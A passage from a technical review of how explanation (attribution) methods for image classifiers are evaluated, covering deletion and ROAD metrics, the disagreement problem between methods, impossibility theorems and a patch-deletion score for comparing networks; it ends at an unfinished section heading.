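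Faithfulness Correlation does without an ordering. It overwrites a random subset $S$ of the pixels, giving the picture $x_S$, and repeats this many times. The score is the correlation across subsets between the attribution removed and the fall in probability:

$$\text{FC} = \mathrm{corr}_S\left(\sum_{i\in S} M_i,\; f(x) - f(x_S)\right)$$

Klein and colleagues used 100 subsets of 224 pixels, each less than half a percent of a standard picture. Blacking out so few scattered pixels may hardly change the probability, which would leave little variation to correlate. Nishankar and colleagues found the metric uninformative in their 2026 benchmark.

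### Pictures unlike any in the training data

If the network's predicted probability falls after thousands of pixels in a photograph are blacked out, those pixels may have mattered, or the prediction may have changed because the altered photograph looks unlike the images in ImageNet. Tomsett and colleagues point out that it is impossible to know in advance which replacement value will keep an image close enough to the training data.

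A metric can rank a map highly even when the map contains no information about the network. Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023), in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, applied 14 metrics to nine attribution methods and three dummy maps: random noise, an edge filter and a fixed bright spot in the centre. On ResNet-50, the random map ranked well on Pixel Flipping (another name for deletion), probably because removing random pixels scatters black dots over the whole picture. Stassin and colleagues warn that gradient maps, which are also scattered, will usually beat other maps on faithfulness metrics. None of the faithfulness metrics consistently ranked all three dummy maps at the bottom.

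The replacement colour also affects the ranking. Stassin and colleagues ranked the same maps with black, white, random and uniform replacement values, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For Pixel Flipping, τ was sometimes below 0.2, so at most about 60% of pairs kept their order. For Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, τ stayed above 0.85. But Selectivity also gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50, so its stability is not evidence that its rankings are correct.

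Møller and colleagues conclude from a similar test on ConvNeXt, a recent CNN, that the scores depend on the replacement but the ranking looks stable. But the ranking of RISE and Integrated Gradients reversed when insertion and deletion used different replacements. With the same replacement for both, RISE beat Integrated Gradients whether they used noise (0.27 against 0.14), zeros (0.27 against 0.19) or blur (0.20 against 0.16). In their main results, which use blur for insertion and zeros for deletion, Integrated Gradients won by 0.33 to 0.25. This mixture may help explanations that highlight scattered pixels in both tests, since blacking out those pixels does a lot of damage and restoring them quickly sharpens a blurred picture.

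### How the network's confidence changes the score

A network is well calibrated if, for example, the predictions it makes with 80% probability are right 80% of the time. The usual way to correct poor calibration is temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant $T$ before converting them into probabilities. This can change the deletion score even though it changes neither the predictions nor the order of the pixels in a gradient map of the class score.

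With two classes, the probability depends only on the lead $g$ of one class score over the other: $p = 1/(1+e^{-g/T})$. Suppose the lead starts at 6. Removing pixels in map A's order reduces it to 1 at the first step, and the second step leaves it unchanged. Removing them in map B's order reduces it to 5 and then to −1.

| | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
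| Map A, T = 1 | 0.998 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.82 |
| Map B, T = 1 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.269 | 0.75 |
| Map A, T = 4 | 0.818 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.65 |
| Map B, T = 4 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.438 | 0.68 |

Map A's deletion score improves from 0.82 to 0.65 although neither the map nor any decision has changed. The ranking also reverses, with B better at $T=1$ and A better at $T=4$. Two architectures trained in different ways will often differ in confidence, so a difference in their deletion scores need not reflect a difference in their explanations.

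Tomsett and colleagues saw something similar in real data. Their CNN classified 59% of the test images with a confidence above 0.99. When they removed the least relevant pixels first, two methods that also give negative scores, gradient times input and SHAP, did worse than a random order. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less, the same methods did better than random. Images classified with less confidence may differ in other ways too, so this result is only suggestive. The in-domain single-deletion score, a metric from 2024, is designed to avoid both the unfamiliar images and the dependence on confidence.

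### Retraining, and what the holes give away

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), a different solution to the problem of unfamiliar images. ROAR makes maps for all the training images, overwrites the pixels they mark as most relevant, and trains a new network on the damaged images. The new network has the same structure and starting weights as the original, but it is used to damaged images. If its accuracy still collapses, the missing pixels must have held information that the task needs.

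ROAR takes a lot of computation, because every method and every removal level requires a new training run. It also cannot score an individual map, which is why Tomsett and colleagues left it out of their study. More fundamentally, ROAR tests a different network from the one the maps explain. Suppose either the ears or the tail is enough to identify a dog, and the original network uses only the ears. A perfect map marks the ears, but a network retrained without them can use the tail and lose almost no accuracy.

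The holes themselves can also reveal the class. If a map traces the outline of a dog, removing those pixels leaves a dog-shaped hole, which the new network can learn to recognise. Let $C$ be the class, $M$ the mask of removed pixels and $X'$ the damaged picture, and let $I$ measure how much one thing tells us about another. Then

$$I(C;X') = I(C;X'\mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M\mid X')$$

The first term on the right is the information about the class in the damaged picture once we know where the holes are. The second is the information about the class in the shape of the holes, and the third is how much the shape would add for someone who already has the damaged picture. Holes filled with black are plainly visible, so the third term is zero and the information in the shape counts in full. If the filled-in pixels look real, the network can't detect where the holes are, and the third term can cancel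 the second.

ROAD (remove and debias), which Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, aims for this. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, since a perfectly smooth patch would be noticeable. This keeps the images closer to normal ones, so ROAD skips retraining.

ROAD may also be biased, in favour of coarse attribution maps. In LATEC, the benchmark by Klein and colleagues, the deletion score and ROAD rank 17 attribution methods almost independently, with a Spearman correlation of −0.18 between the published ranks. The top six on ROAD are the three attention methods and the three CAM methods, whose maps are coarse. The bottom six, including Integrated Gradients and LRP, all work backwards from the class score to individual pixels. On deletion, Integrated Gradients ranks first and the CAM methods rank 12th to 14th. One explanation is that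 an isolated pixel can be restored almost perfectly from its neighbours, but the middle of a large hole cannot. That would favour scattered maps on deletion and coarse maps on ROAD. However, the attention methods run only on transformers, so their ranks come from fewer networks.

### Localisation and chance

The Pointing Game doesn't require altered pictures, but its scores are hard to interpret without knowing how large the objects are. The strongest pixel of a random map is equally likely to be anywhere in a picture of $H \times W$ pixels, so it lies inside the object's box $B$, and scores a hit, with probability $|B|/(HW)$.

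The energy-based version uses the whole map, and its score is the share of the total attribution that falls inside the box:

$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{i\in B} M_i}{\sum_{i} M_i}$$

A constant map again scores $|B|/(HW)$. This version also counts weak attribution in the background, which does not affect the Pointing Game, so a noisy map with its peak in the right place can do well on the Pointing Game but poorly on this version.

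We can correct a method's score for chance by dividing its improvement over a random pixel by the largest improvement possible. For the ResNet-50 results of Nishankar and colleagues, where chance was about 0.61, Grad-CAM's 0.98 becomes (0.98 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61) = 0.95, and the plain gradient's 0.82 becomes 0.54. The correction widens the gap between the two methods from 0.16 to 0.41, but it can't separate methods whose scores are all close to 1.

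Other localisation metrics need a threshold. *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Aksoy, 2025) compared seven methods on 500 skin images by measuring how much the pixels above a threshold overlap with the outlined lesion. LIME, which hides regions of a picture and fits a simple model to the effects, ranked fourth at a threshold of 0.3 and first at 0.7. Its score was 0.157 both times, so its rank rose only because the other methods' scores changed. Aksoy recommends combining the results from 19 thresholds, which put another method, XRAI, first. This is less arbitrary than picking one threshold, but weighting them all equally is still a choice.

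Localisation also assumes that the network used the object to make its prediction. If a network recognises cows by the grass around them, a faithful map highlights the grass outside the bounding box and scores poorly. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* likewise notes that a low score on its own metrics can come from a good network with a poor explanation or from a poor network with a faithful one.

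### Max-Sensitivity

Written as a formula, the Max-Sensitivity of a map $M(x)$ is

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le r} \left\| M(x+\epsilon) - M(x) \right\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a disturbance of the picture that changes no pixel value by more than $r$. Software cannot try every disturbance, so it draws a few at random and keeps the worst result. That result is therefore a lower bound on the true worst case, and it tends to rise with the number of draws. LATEC and Stassin et al. each used ten draws.

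A map that never changes gets a perfect sensitivity score of zero, and in the tests by Stassin and colleagues, the fixed bright spot came first. But if small disturbances change which features a network uses, a faithful map should change too, which worsens its score. High sensitivity on a particular architecture can therefore accurately reflect an unstable network.

Relative stability metrics are meant to allow for this by comparing the change in the map with the change in the input, the network's output or its internal features. They can rank methods very differently from Max-Sensitivity. In LATEC, Integrated Gradients ranked first of 17 on Max-Sensitivity for images but 11th or 12th on the three relative metrics. Expected Gradients, a variant that averages over several baselines, ranked seventh on Max-Sensitivity and first on all three relative metrics.

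### Reliability from image to image

In the test by Tomsett and colleagues, the ranking of the methods varied greatly from image to image, and the amount of variation depended on the colour used to replace pixels. Agreement between images was highest, at 0.48, with the average colour and fell to 0.22 with random colours.

The order of removal mattered even more. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input had the best average score if the average colour replaced them, and SHAP had the best if random colours did. When the least relevant pixels were removed first, gradient times input came last, and the edge detector, which doesn't use the network, was among the best two. Tomsett and colleagues explain that an edge detector gives low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and overwriting these with the average colour removes little information. Overwriting an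 edge with the average colour changes its contrast but doesn't remove it.

They also compared the two orders image by image. For SHAP, the correlation between the AOPC scores was 0.77. Because a high AOPC is good in one order and bad in the other, the images on which SHAP did well by one test were mostly those on which it did badly by the other. Both scores probably rise when a prediction is fragile and almost any damage lowers the probability. In that case, much of the variation comes from the picture and the network, and little from the map.

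*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) offers a more reliable alternative. It arranges four pictures in a mosaic, two of them from the target class, and measures precision, the share of positive attribution that falls on those two. This is the energy-based Pointing Game with a chance level of one half. Agreement between images about the ranking of eight methods was as follows:

| Mosaics | ResNet-50 | VGG-11 |
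|---|---|---|
| Cats and sports cars | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Two similar breeds of mountain dog | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Only two of these six values pass the usual threshold of 0.65, both on ResNet-50. A metric's reliability therefore depends on the combination of network and data, and a researcher who establishes it on one network cannot assume it for another. The ranking of explanation methods also changed between networks. On the ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the best average precision on ResNet-50 but only the fifth best on VGG-11.

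Reliability is also not enough, because high agreement can reflect a fixed property of an explanation method. Sensitivity, another metric in the same study, is the positive share of the attribution on the target pictures. On the mountain dogs, it reached an agreement of 0.98 on ResNet-50, although the two breeds are hard to tell apart. One of the methods produces hardly any negative values, so it scores well on every mosaic regardless of what the picture shows.

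### How far 20 metrics agree

LATEC is the largest test of whether metrics agree. It covers 17 attribution methods, 20 metrics and three kinds of data: images, 3D scans and point clouds, which represent a shape as points in space. For each kind, it uses three datasets and three architectures, one of which is a transformer. Not every method runs in every setting, which leaves 7,560 combinations, each scored on 50 inputs.

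Eleven of the metrics measure faithfulness, six measure robustness and three measure complexity, meaning how concise a map is. Klein and colleagues tested whether the ranks a method receives from metrics of the same type vary less than random ranks would. For images, the ranks varied less than random ranks in only 44% of cases for faithfulness and 40% for robustness. With so few metrics, the test can miss real agreement, so the ranks in the other cases are not necessarily random. The spread of faithfulness ranks was about the same on all three image architectures, at 3.3 to 3.5 places, which suggests that changing the network does not remove the disagreement between faithfulness metrics.

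The explanation method matters much more. The faithfulness metrics agreed in every case for Expected Gradients and in none for Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the picture. Occlusion ranked third on Region Perturbation, a metric that also overwrites whole regions, but 16th on Pixel Flipping. A method can therefore do well simply because it works the same way as the metric.

The three complexity metrics agreed in every case, probably because they all treat each pixel separately. As a result, they rate a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact patch. Klein and colleagues consider this counter-intuitive and advise caution.

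Their proposed ranking scheme shows how much the metrics disagree. For each metric, they take the median score over the 50 inputs, average the medians over datasets and architectures, and then rank the methods. They report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks across metrics. Expected Gradients, for example, has a mean faithfulness rank of 5.9 for images, with a standard deviation of 3.4. Averaging ranks is better than averaging raw scores with different units. However, the mean rank still depends on the mix of metrics, and several of the 11 are closely related to deletion. Averaging over architectures before ranking also hides any interaction between method and architecture.

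For that question, Klein and colleagues provide separate rankings for CNNs and transformers. They conclude that rankings usually carry over well, with two exceptions: CAM methods and LRP. The exceptions are large. For images, Grad-CAM++ falls from joint fourth of 14 in robustness on the CNNs to joint 15th of 17 on the transformer, and LRP from joint first to 14th. Spearman's correlation between the two published rankings, for the 14 methods that run on both, is:

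| Image rankings, CNNs against transformer | All 14 methods | Without CAM methods and LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.35 | 0.90 |

Whether robustness rankings carry over depends almost entirely on four methods. Leaving them out after seeing the results somewhat favours the conclusion that rankings carry over, but there is an independent reason to treat them separately. Klein and colleagues had to change them for the transformer, using a different propagation rule for LRP and absolute feature values for the CAM methods. Part of the drop may therefore come from comparing different procedures under the same name.

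The metrics' settings also varied between datasets. Where scores barely separated the methods, Klein and colleagues adjusted the settings for that dataset before ranking the methods. For example, the noise in one robustness metric had a standard deviation of 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.0002 on retina scans. Adjusting the settings makes each ranking more informative, but a difference between datasets may then partly reflect the settings.

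### What a high score shows

If insertion and deletion measured faithfulness perfectly, the best explanation would be the map with the best score, and one could simply search for it. Møller and colleagues do this. They leave the network unchanged and train a second network to draw its maps. At each training step they choose a random number $k$, keep the $k$ pixels that the map ranks highest, replace the rest with zeros, blur or noise, and adjust the second network to raise the probability of the original prediction. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and tested it on 1,000 others. The scores are insertion minus deletion, so higher is better:

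| Network | Trained maps | RISE | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.607 | 0.568 | 0.397 | 0.484 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.468 | 0.253 | 0.332 | 0.321 |
| ViT | 0.506 | 0.336 | 0.456 | 0.254 |
| VGG-16 | 0.395 | 0.532 | 0.313 | 0.502 |

The trained maps beat all the other methods in the study on three of the four networks. With them, overwriting less of the picture was also enough to change the prediction (17% on ResNet-50, compared with 24% for RISE). But that test replaces pixels with zeros, as the training did, so it is not independent confirmation.

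A more useful check is to scramble the network's weights and see whether the maps change. They did, with an average correlation of only 0.05 between the old and new maps. This rules out the simplest way for a map to score well without explaining the network, which is to outline the object whatever the network does. The maps could still select pixels that restore the probability in a damaged picture, even though the network relies on other pixels when the picture is intact. For one picture of a hammer, the trained map marks the shaft and the outline of the head, and Møller and colleagues infer that the network does not need most of the head. That may be true, but the network could still use the rest of the head when the picture is intact.

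Low scores are also ambiguous, as the VGG-16 results show. The trained maps ranked fifth on that network, although the training directly targeted the metric. RISE found better-scoring maps, so the low score reflects the training's failure to find them, not a limit of the network. Any method could fail this way on any architecture, so it is risky to conclude from low scores that a network is hard to explain.

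## Why two methods disagree about the same prediction

Two attribution methods can rank the same features differently for the same network and input. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave this problem its name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work in US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 of the 25 (84%) recalled often running into some form of disagreement. In a separate online study, 14 of 19 practitioners (74%) said they had encountered the problem at work.

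The interviewees mostly looked at the five to ten most important features. They counted it as a disagreement if two methods gave different top features, put them in a different order, or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of them thought that the raw values were not comparable. Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top $k$ features that both methods have in common.
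- Rank agreement counts only the shared features that have the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only the shared features that have the same sign.
- Signed rank agreement requires the same position and the same sign.
- Rank correlation is Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order.

How much two methods disagree depends on the measure. If one method's top three features are A, B, C and the other's are B, A, D, feature agreement is two thirds because both lists include A and B, but rank agreement is zero because no feature has the same position in both.

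Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to four datasets: criminal defendants (COMPAS, with seven features), loan applicants, news sentences and ImageNet photographs. By their count, they used eight models, from logistic regression to ResNet-18. The six attribution methods were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide features and fit a linear model to the effects, but KernelSHAP weights the combinations of hidden features so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.

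On the defendants' data, the plain gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed closely with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. This pattern did not fully carry over to the news sentences, where all four gradient methods correlated well with one another. On the photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the unit of explanation may matter, since LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions and the gradient methods scored single pixels. But the methods and the units changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

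Practitioners had no agreed way to choose between conflicting explanations. Of the 14 in the online study who had encountered such conflicts at work, seven relied on a favourite method or a rule of thumb, five had no solution, and two used a metric. When participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations, they often justified their choice by a method's theory or how recent it was, without mentioning the explanation itself.

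### One score, several questions

The earlier example of a score that stops rising at $x = 1$ needs only a second feature to show how methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a lender scores applicants by

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1, 1) + 0.5\,x_2$$

where $x_1$ is the number of years in the current job, which counts only up to one year, and $x_2$ is the number of guarantors. An applicant with two years in the job and one guarantor scores 1.5.

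| Method | Years in job | Guarantors | Most important |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 0.5 | Guarantors |
| SmoothGrad, noise with standard deviation 1 | 0.16 | 0.5 | Guarantors |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | Years in job |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | Guarantors |

The gradient shows what this applicant could change to get a higher score. Another year in the job would add nothing, but another guarantor would add 0.5. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over nearby applicants, about 16% of whom have less than a year in the job.

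Integrated Gradients divides the difference between this applicant's score and the baseline's among the input features. Compared with someone who has no time in the job and no guarantor, the applicant scores 1.5 points higher, and 1 of those points comes from the job. Compared with someone who has been in the job for a year and has no guarantor, the applicant scores only 0.5 points higher, all of it from the guarantor. Changing the baseline reduces the job's attribution from 1 to 0, although the applicant and the scoring rule stay the same.

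This also explains the pattern in the defendants' data. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad measure slopes, while gradient times input and Integrated Gradients estimate contributions to the score.

A single method can give conflicting explanations of the same prediction when its settings change. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that detects floods in satellite radar images. They altered patches of the image and recorded how the network's output changed, varying only the size and shape of the patches and what replaced them. Some of the resulting explanation maps contradicted one another. The choice of replacement is a particular problem with radar because its values have a physical meaning. Calm water looks dark, for example, so filling a patch with the lowest value may add something that looks like water instead of removing information.

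### Testing methods against known effects

Nobody knows the correct attribution for a real network, but researchers can simulate data in which they know each feature's effect. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, generated outcomes by summing the separate effects of 12 features and adding noise, then trained networks to predict them. They repeated each setting 200 times. For each feature, they correlated its attributions with its true effects across 1,000 test cases.

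They divided the methods into four groups:

| Group | Examples | What the attribution measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Plain gradient, SmoothGrad | How strongly the output reacts to a small change |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, LRP | Contribution compared with a built-in baseline, often zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | Contribution compared with a baseline the user chooses |
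| Shapley-based | Expected Gradients, DeepSHAP | Contribution compared with the average over many baselines |

DeepLIFT passes differences from a baseline back through the network, and DeepSHAP averages its results over many baselines.

The Shapley-based methods correlated highly with the true effects throughout, as did the reference-based methods when the baseline was each feature's average. Gradient times input did well on linear effects but much worse on non-linear ones. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad did badly, with correlations around zero for continuous features. This is weaker evidence against these two methods than it seems, because a feature with a linear effect has the same true slope in every case, and nothing can correlate with a constant.

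The plain gradient did much better in a different test. Koenen and Wright simulated 20 features, only ten of which affected the outcome, and checked how well each method's top ten matched those ten. The plain gradient was nearly perfect for linear and categorical effects. Methods with a single baseline were noticeably worse, although they had done well in the first test. For non-linear effects and large samples, Shapley-based methods did best.

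Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. The simulations support this, but their design also favours it. If a network adds up separate functions $g_j$ of single features, Integrated Gradients with baseline $b$ gives feature $j$ the attribution

$$g_j(x_j) - g_j(b_j)$$

The second term is the same for every case, so changing the baseline shifts all of a feature's attributions by a constant. This has no effect on a correlation across cases, but it can easily change which feature ranks first in a single case. If features interact, the shift is no longer constant. For $f = x_1x_2$, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) lowers the first feature's attribution by $x_2/2$, which varies from case to case. Koenen and Wright acknowledge that they simulated no interactions or correlated features and used only networks with dense layers. It is therefore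 still unknown how much of the disagreement on image classifiers comes from baselines.

### When a disagreement is informative

One reply to the disagreement problem is that most reported disagreements don't count as evidence about the model. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that a disagreement is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share four choices: the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, the distribution of altered inputs, and the value function, which defines the model's score when some features are missing. Otherwise, they write, the disagreement reflects differences in those choices.

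A result from January 2026 partly supports them. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, prove that if two methods in their framework treat missing features in the same way, any remaining difference between their attributions is a weighted sum of interactions between features. They illustrate this with

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + x_3 + 2x_4$$

where $x_1$ averages zero and $x_2$ is equally often 1 and −1. One method measures the effect of knowing $x_1$ alone, which is 0 because the interaction averages out. Another measures the effect of adding $x_1$ once all the other features are known, which is $3x_1x_2$. The difference is exactly the interaction, so it does tell the user something about the model. If we look only at cases with $x_2 = 1$, both methods give $3x_1$ and the disagreement disappears. Herbinger and colleagues propose an algorithm that divides the data into regions of this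 kind.

However, some of the other disagreements do reflect the model. In the lending example, multiplying the gradient by the applicant's distance from the zero baseline gives (0, 0.5), while Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0.5). The two results would be identical for a linear function, so the gap for the years in the job proves that the model's score is not linear between the baseline and the applicant. A disagreement between methods with different settings can also contain information about the data. In the example from Herbinger and colleagues, $x_4$ depends on $x_3$. The attribution of $x_4$ is $2x_4$ if the method ignores this dependence, but includes the expected value of $x_3$ if the method takes it into account.

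The condition is also very strict. Two methods that share all four choices have little left to disagree about, so applying it literally would dismiss nearly every disagreement that practitioners meet. It works better as a warning to check the settings first. Sarpong and Commey propose a protocol for this:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same units, such as pixels or regions.
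2. Compare the value functions and the baselines.
3. Estimate each method's approximation error by comparing it with a run that uses a larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if the methods still differ after these checks.

LIME and Integrated Gradients on the photographs would fail the first check because LIME scored regions and Integrated Gradients scored pixels. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad would fail the second because SmoothGrad has no baseline. The third check matters because software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients with a sum over a limited number of points. With a zero baseline, the correct attribution for the years in the job is 1. A sum over five evenly spaced points that ends at the applicant gives 0.8, and a single point at the applicant gives 0, the same as the plain gradient. Using too few points to save computation can therefore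 produce a disagreement on its own.

Two methods can disagree even after checks confirm that they explain the same output in the same units, use the same baseline and are computed exactly. For $f = x_1^2x_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2/3, 1/3) and the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), because the two methods use different rules to divide the joint effect of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Such checks can therefore show that a disagreement is real, but not which attribution to use.

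### What an attribution cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more serious limit. It concerns users who look at an attribution and infer how the model behaves near the input, for instance whether increasing a feature would raise the score. Under certain conditions, this inference can be no better than random guessing. The conditions are:

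- The method is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over the baselines.
- The method is linear, so that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.
- The possible models include functions made of a few straight pieces, which is easily true of neural networks.
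- The baselines do not all lie in the small neighbourhood that the user is asking about.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, are both complete and linear.

The lending example shows why the result holds. Suppose the lender replaces $\min(x_1, 1)$ with another function $g(x_1)$ that has the same values at 0 and 2:

| $g(x_1)$ | Attribution at $x_1 = 2$, zero baseline | Slope at $x_1 = 2$ |
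|---|---|---|
| $\min(x_1, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $x_1/2$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| $2x_1$ up to 1, then $3 - x_1$ | 1 | −1 |

The attribution is $g(2) - g(0) = 1$ for all three functions. An extra year in the job would leave the first score unchanged, raise the second and lower the third, but the applicant can't tell from the attribution which of these would happen. Anyone who takes an attribution of 1 to mean "more would help" is right about the second function and wrong about the third. More generally, in the worst case, a user is no more likely to detect a behaviour when the model has it than to wrongly detect it when the model behaves differently.

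This worst-case result proves that misleading models exist, not that trained networks are usually like this. It also doesn't cover the plain gradient, which isn't complete. The gradient gives the correct slope for all three functions, though only for very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know and testing it directly by running the model repeatedly. Here, a user could compare the scores at $x_1 = 2$ and $x_1 = 2.1$.

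The theorem does not prove that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values with the same baseline agree perfectly for all three functions above, and would do so for any model that adds up functions of single features, however it behaves near the input. Their agreement is therefore no evidence that either attribution describes this behaviour correctly.

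A newer theorem deals with retraining rather than a single fixed network. When features are strongly correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. If one model relies more on A and an equally accurate model relies more on B, any ranking of A and B that stays the same for both will be wrong about at least one model. The alternatives are to change the ranking between models or leave A and B unranked. The proof is four lines long, and a formal version has been checked in the proof language Lean.

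### Training networks so that explanations agree

Instead of choosing between conflicting explanations, one can train a network on which they conflict less. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a reward for agreement to the usual training objective:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\big(\mu\, s + (1-\mu)\, p\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary prediction error, and $s$ and $p$ are the Spearman and Pearson correlations between two explanations of the same prediction. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much agreement counts, and $\mu$ divides that weight between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign instead of the minus, presumably a misprint, since a plus would reward disagreement.

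One study trained small networks on three tabular datasets, rewarding agreement between two explanation methods, the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients. On California housing data, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the share of feature pairs that these two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96% on unseen cases. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, for example from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME. On the electricity price dataset, the training lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

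The starting level of 87% is surprising because Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between the same two methods. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe Integrated Gradients as the average gradient along the path, so they may have left out the multiplication by the distance from the baseline. Both methods would then measure slopes, which would make them agree more.

The training changes the network and leaves the explanation methods as they were. The gradient at an input equals the average gradient along the path if the function is a straight line, so training can increase agreement by making the network more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that their networks did become more linear. Linearity doesn't fully account for the gain in agreement, though, because networks that they made similarly linear by penalising large weights showed almost no gain. In the lending example,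 replacing $\min(x_1, 1)$ with $x_1/2$ would make the two slopes equal and leave this applicant's score unchanged, but the explanations would then describe a different scoring rule, which would give a different score to an applicant with one year in the job.

To check that the explanations were still informative, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features with no predictive value. With LIME on the electricity data, a random feature appeared in the top five in 11.8% of cases after normal training and 9.1% after training for agreement. With SmoothGrad on the bank marketing data, the share fell from 43.1% to under 1%. So the training did not produce agreement by making the explanations meaningless. But the test doesn't show that the methods rank the useful features correctly. Schwarzschild and colleagues say that consensus doesn't in itself make a model more interpretable, and that its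 practical benefit is making the choice of method matter less.

Methods can also agree because they share a weakness. LIME and KernelSHAP both query the model with artificial inputs that may not resemble real data. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who showed that someone can build a model that discriminates on real cases but not on the artificial ones. If such a model discriminated by race, both methods could wrongly indicate that race played no part in its decisions.

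## Whether some architectures yield better explanations than others

Choosing an architecture that explanation methods already explain well would be simpler than training a network so that the methods agree. That works only if the ranking of architectures stays much the same when the attribution method changes. The choice also depends on the measure of quality, since a network can do well on one measure and badly on another. Some studies rank networks by how correct their attribution maps are, others by how well the maps locate objects or how little they change.

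### A score for comparing networks

Ordinary deletion scores are a poor basis for comparing networks because they depend on each network's confidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, designed the in-domain single-deletion score to avoid this. It works as follows:

1. Divide every picture into a 4 × 4 grid of patches.
2. Take a pretrained network and train it for 30 more passes through the training pictures. In half of the pictures, overwrite one randomly chosen patch with zeros.
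3. For each test picture, delete each of the 16 patches in turn and record how far the class score falls.
4. Make an attribution map of the intact picture and add up the attribution within each patch.
5. Compute Spearman's correlation between the 16 drops and the 16 sums, and average it over all test pictures.

With $F_c$ for the class score, $M$ for the map and $x_n^{p_m}$ for picture $n$ without patch $p_m$, the score is

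$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho\left(\Big\langle \sum_{i\in p_m} M_i(x_n)\Big\rangle_m,\; \Big\langle F_c(x_n)-F_c(x_n^{p_m})\Big\rangle_m\right)$$

Suppose there are only four patches. Deleting them lowers the class score by 5, 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and their values in the map are 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05. The map has the second and third patches in the wrong order, so the correlation is 0.8. Dividing all class scores by 4, as temperature scaling might, shrinks the drops but leaves their order and the correlation unchanged. Each network's maps are compared with that network's own drops, so correlations from different networks are comparable.

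The extra training gets the network used to images with a missing patch. Because the patch is chosen at random, the hole reveals nothing about the class, whereas the removed pixels in ROAR could. The same fine-tuned network also works for all attribution methods. Without fine-tuning, Grad-CAM scored higher on ResNet-50 than Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline (0.342 against 0.261), but with fine-tuning it scored lower (0.236 against 0.255).

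Hesse and colleagues found little sign that fine-tuning made the network work differently from the original. The probability of the correct class differed by 0.049 on average between the original and the fine-tuned ResNet-50, compared with 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The ranking of methods was also stable, with correlations of at least 0.90 when they changed the number of patches, the replacement values or the random seed of the fine-tuning. But these correlations are for the ranking of methods on ResNet-50, and the ranking of networks might be less stable.

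The score also cannot measure detail within a patch, and it deletes only one patch at a time. If the network can recognize a dog from either its ears or its tail, deleting one of them changes the output little, so correctly marking both does not raise a map's score.

### Which networks score highest

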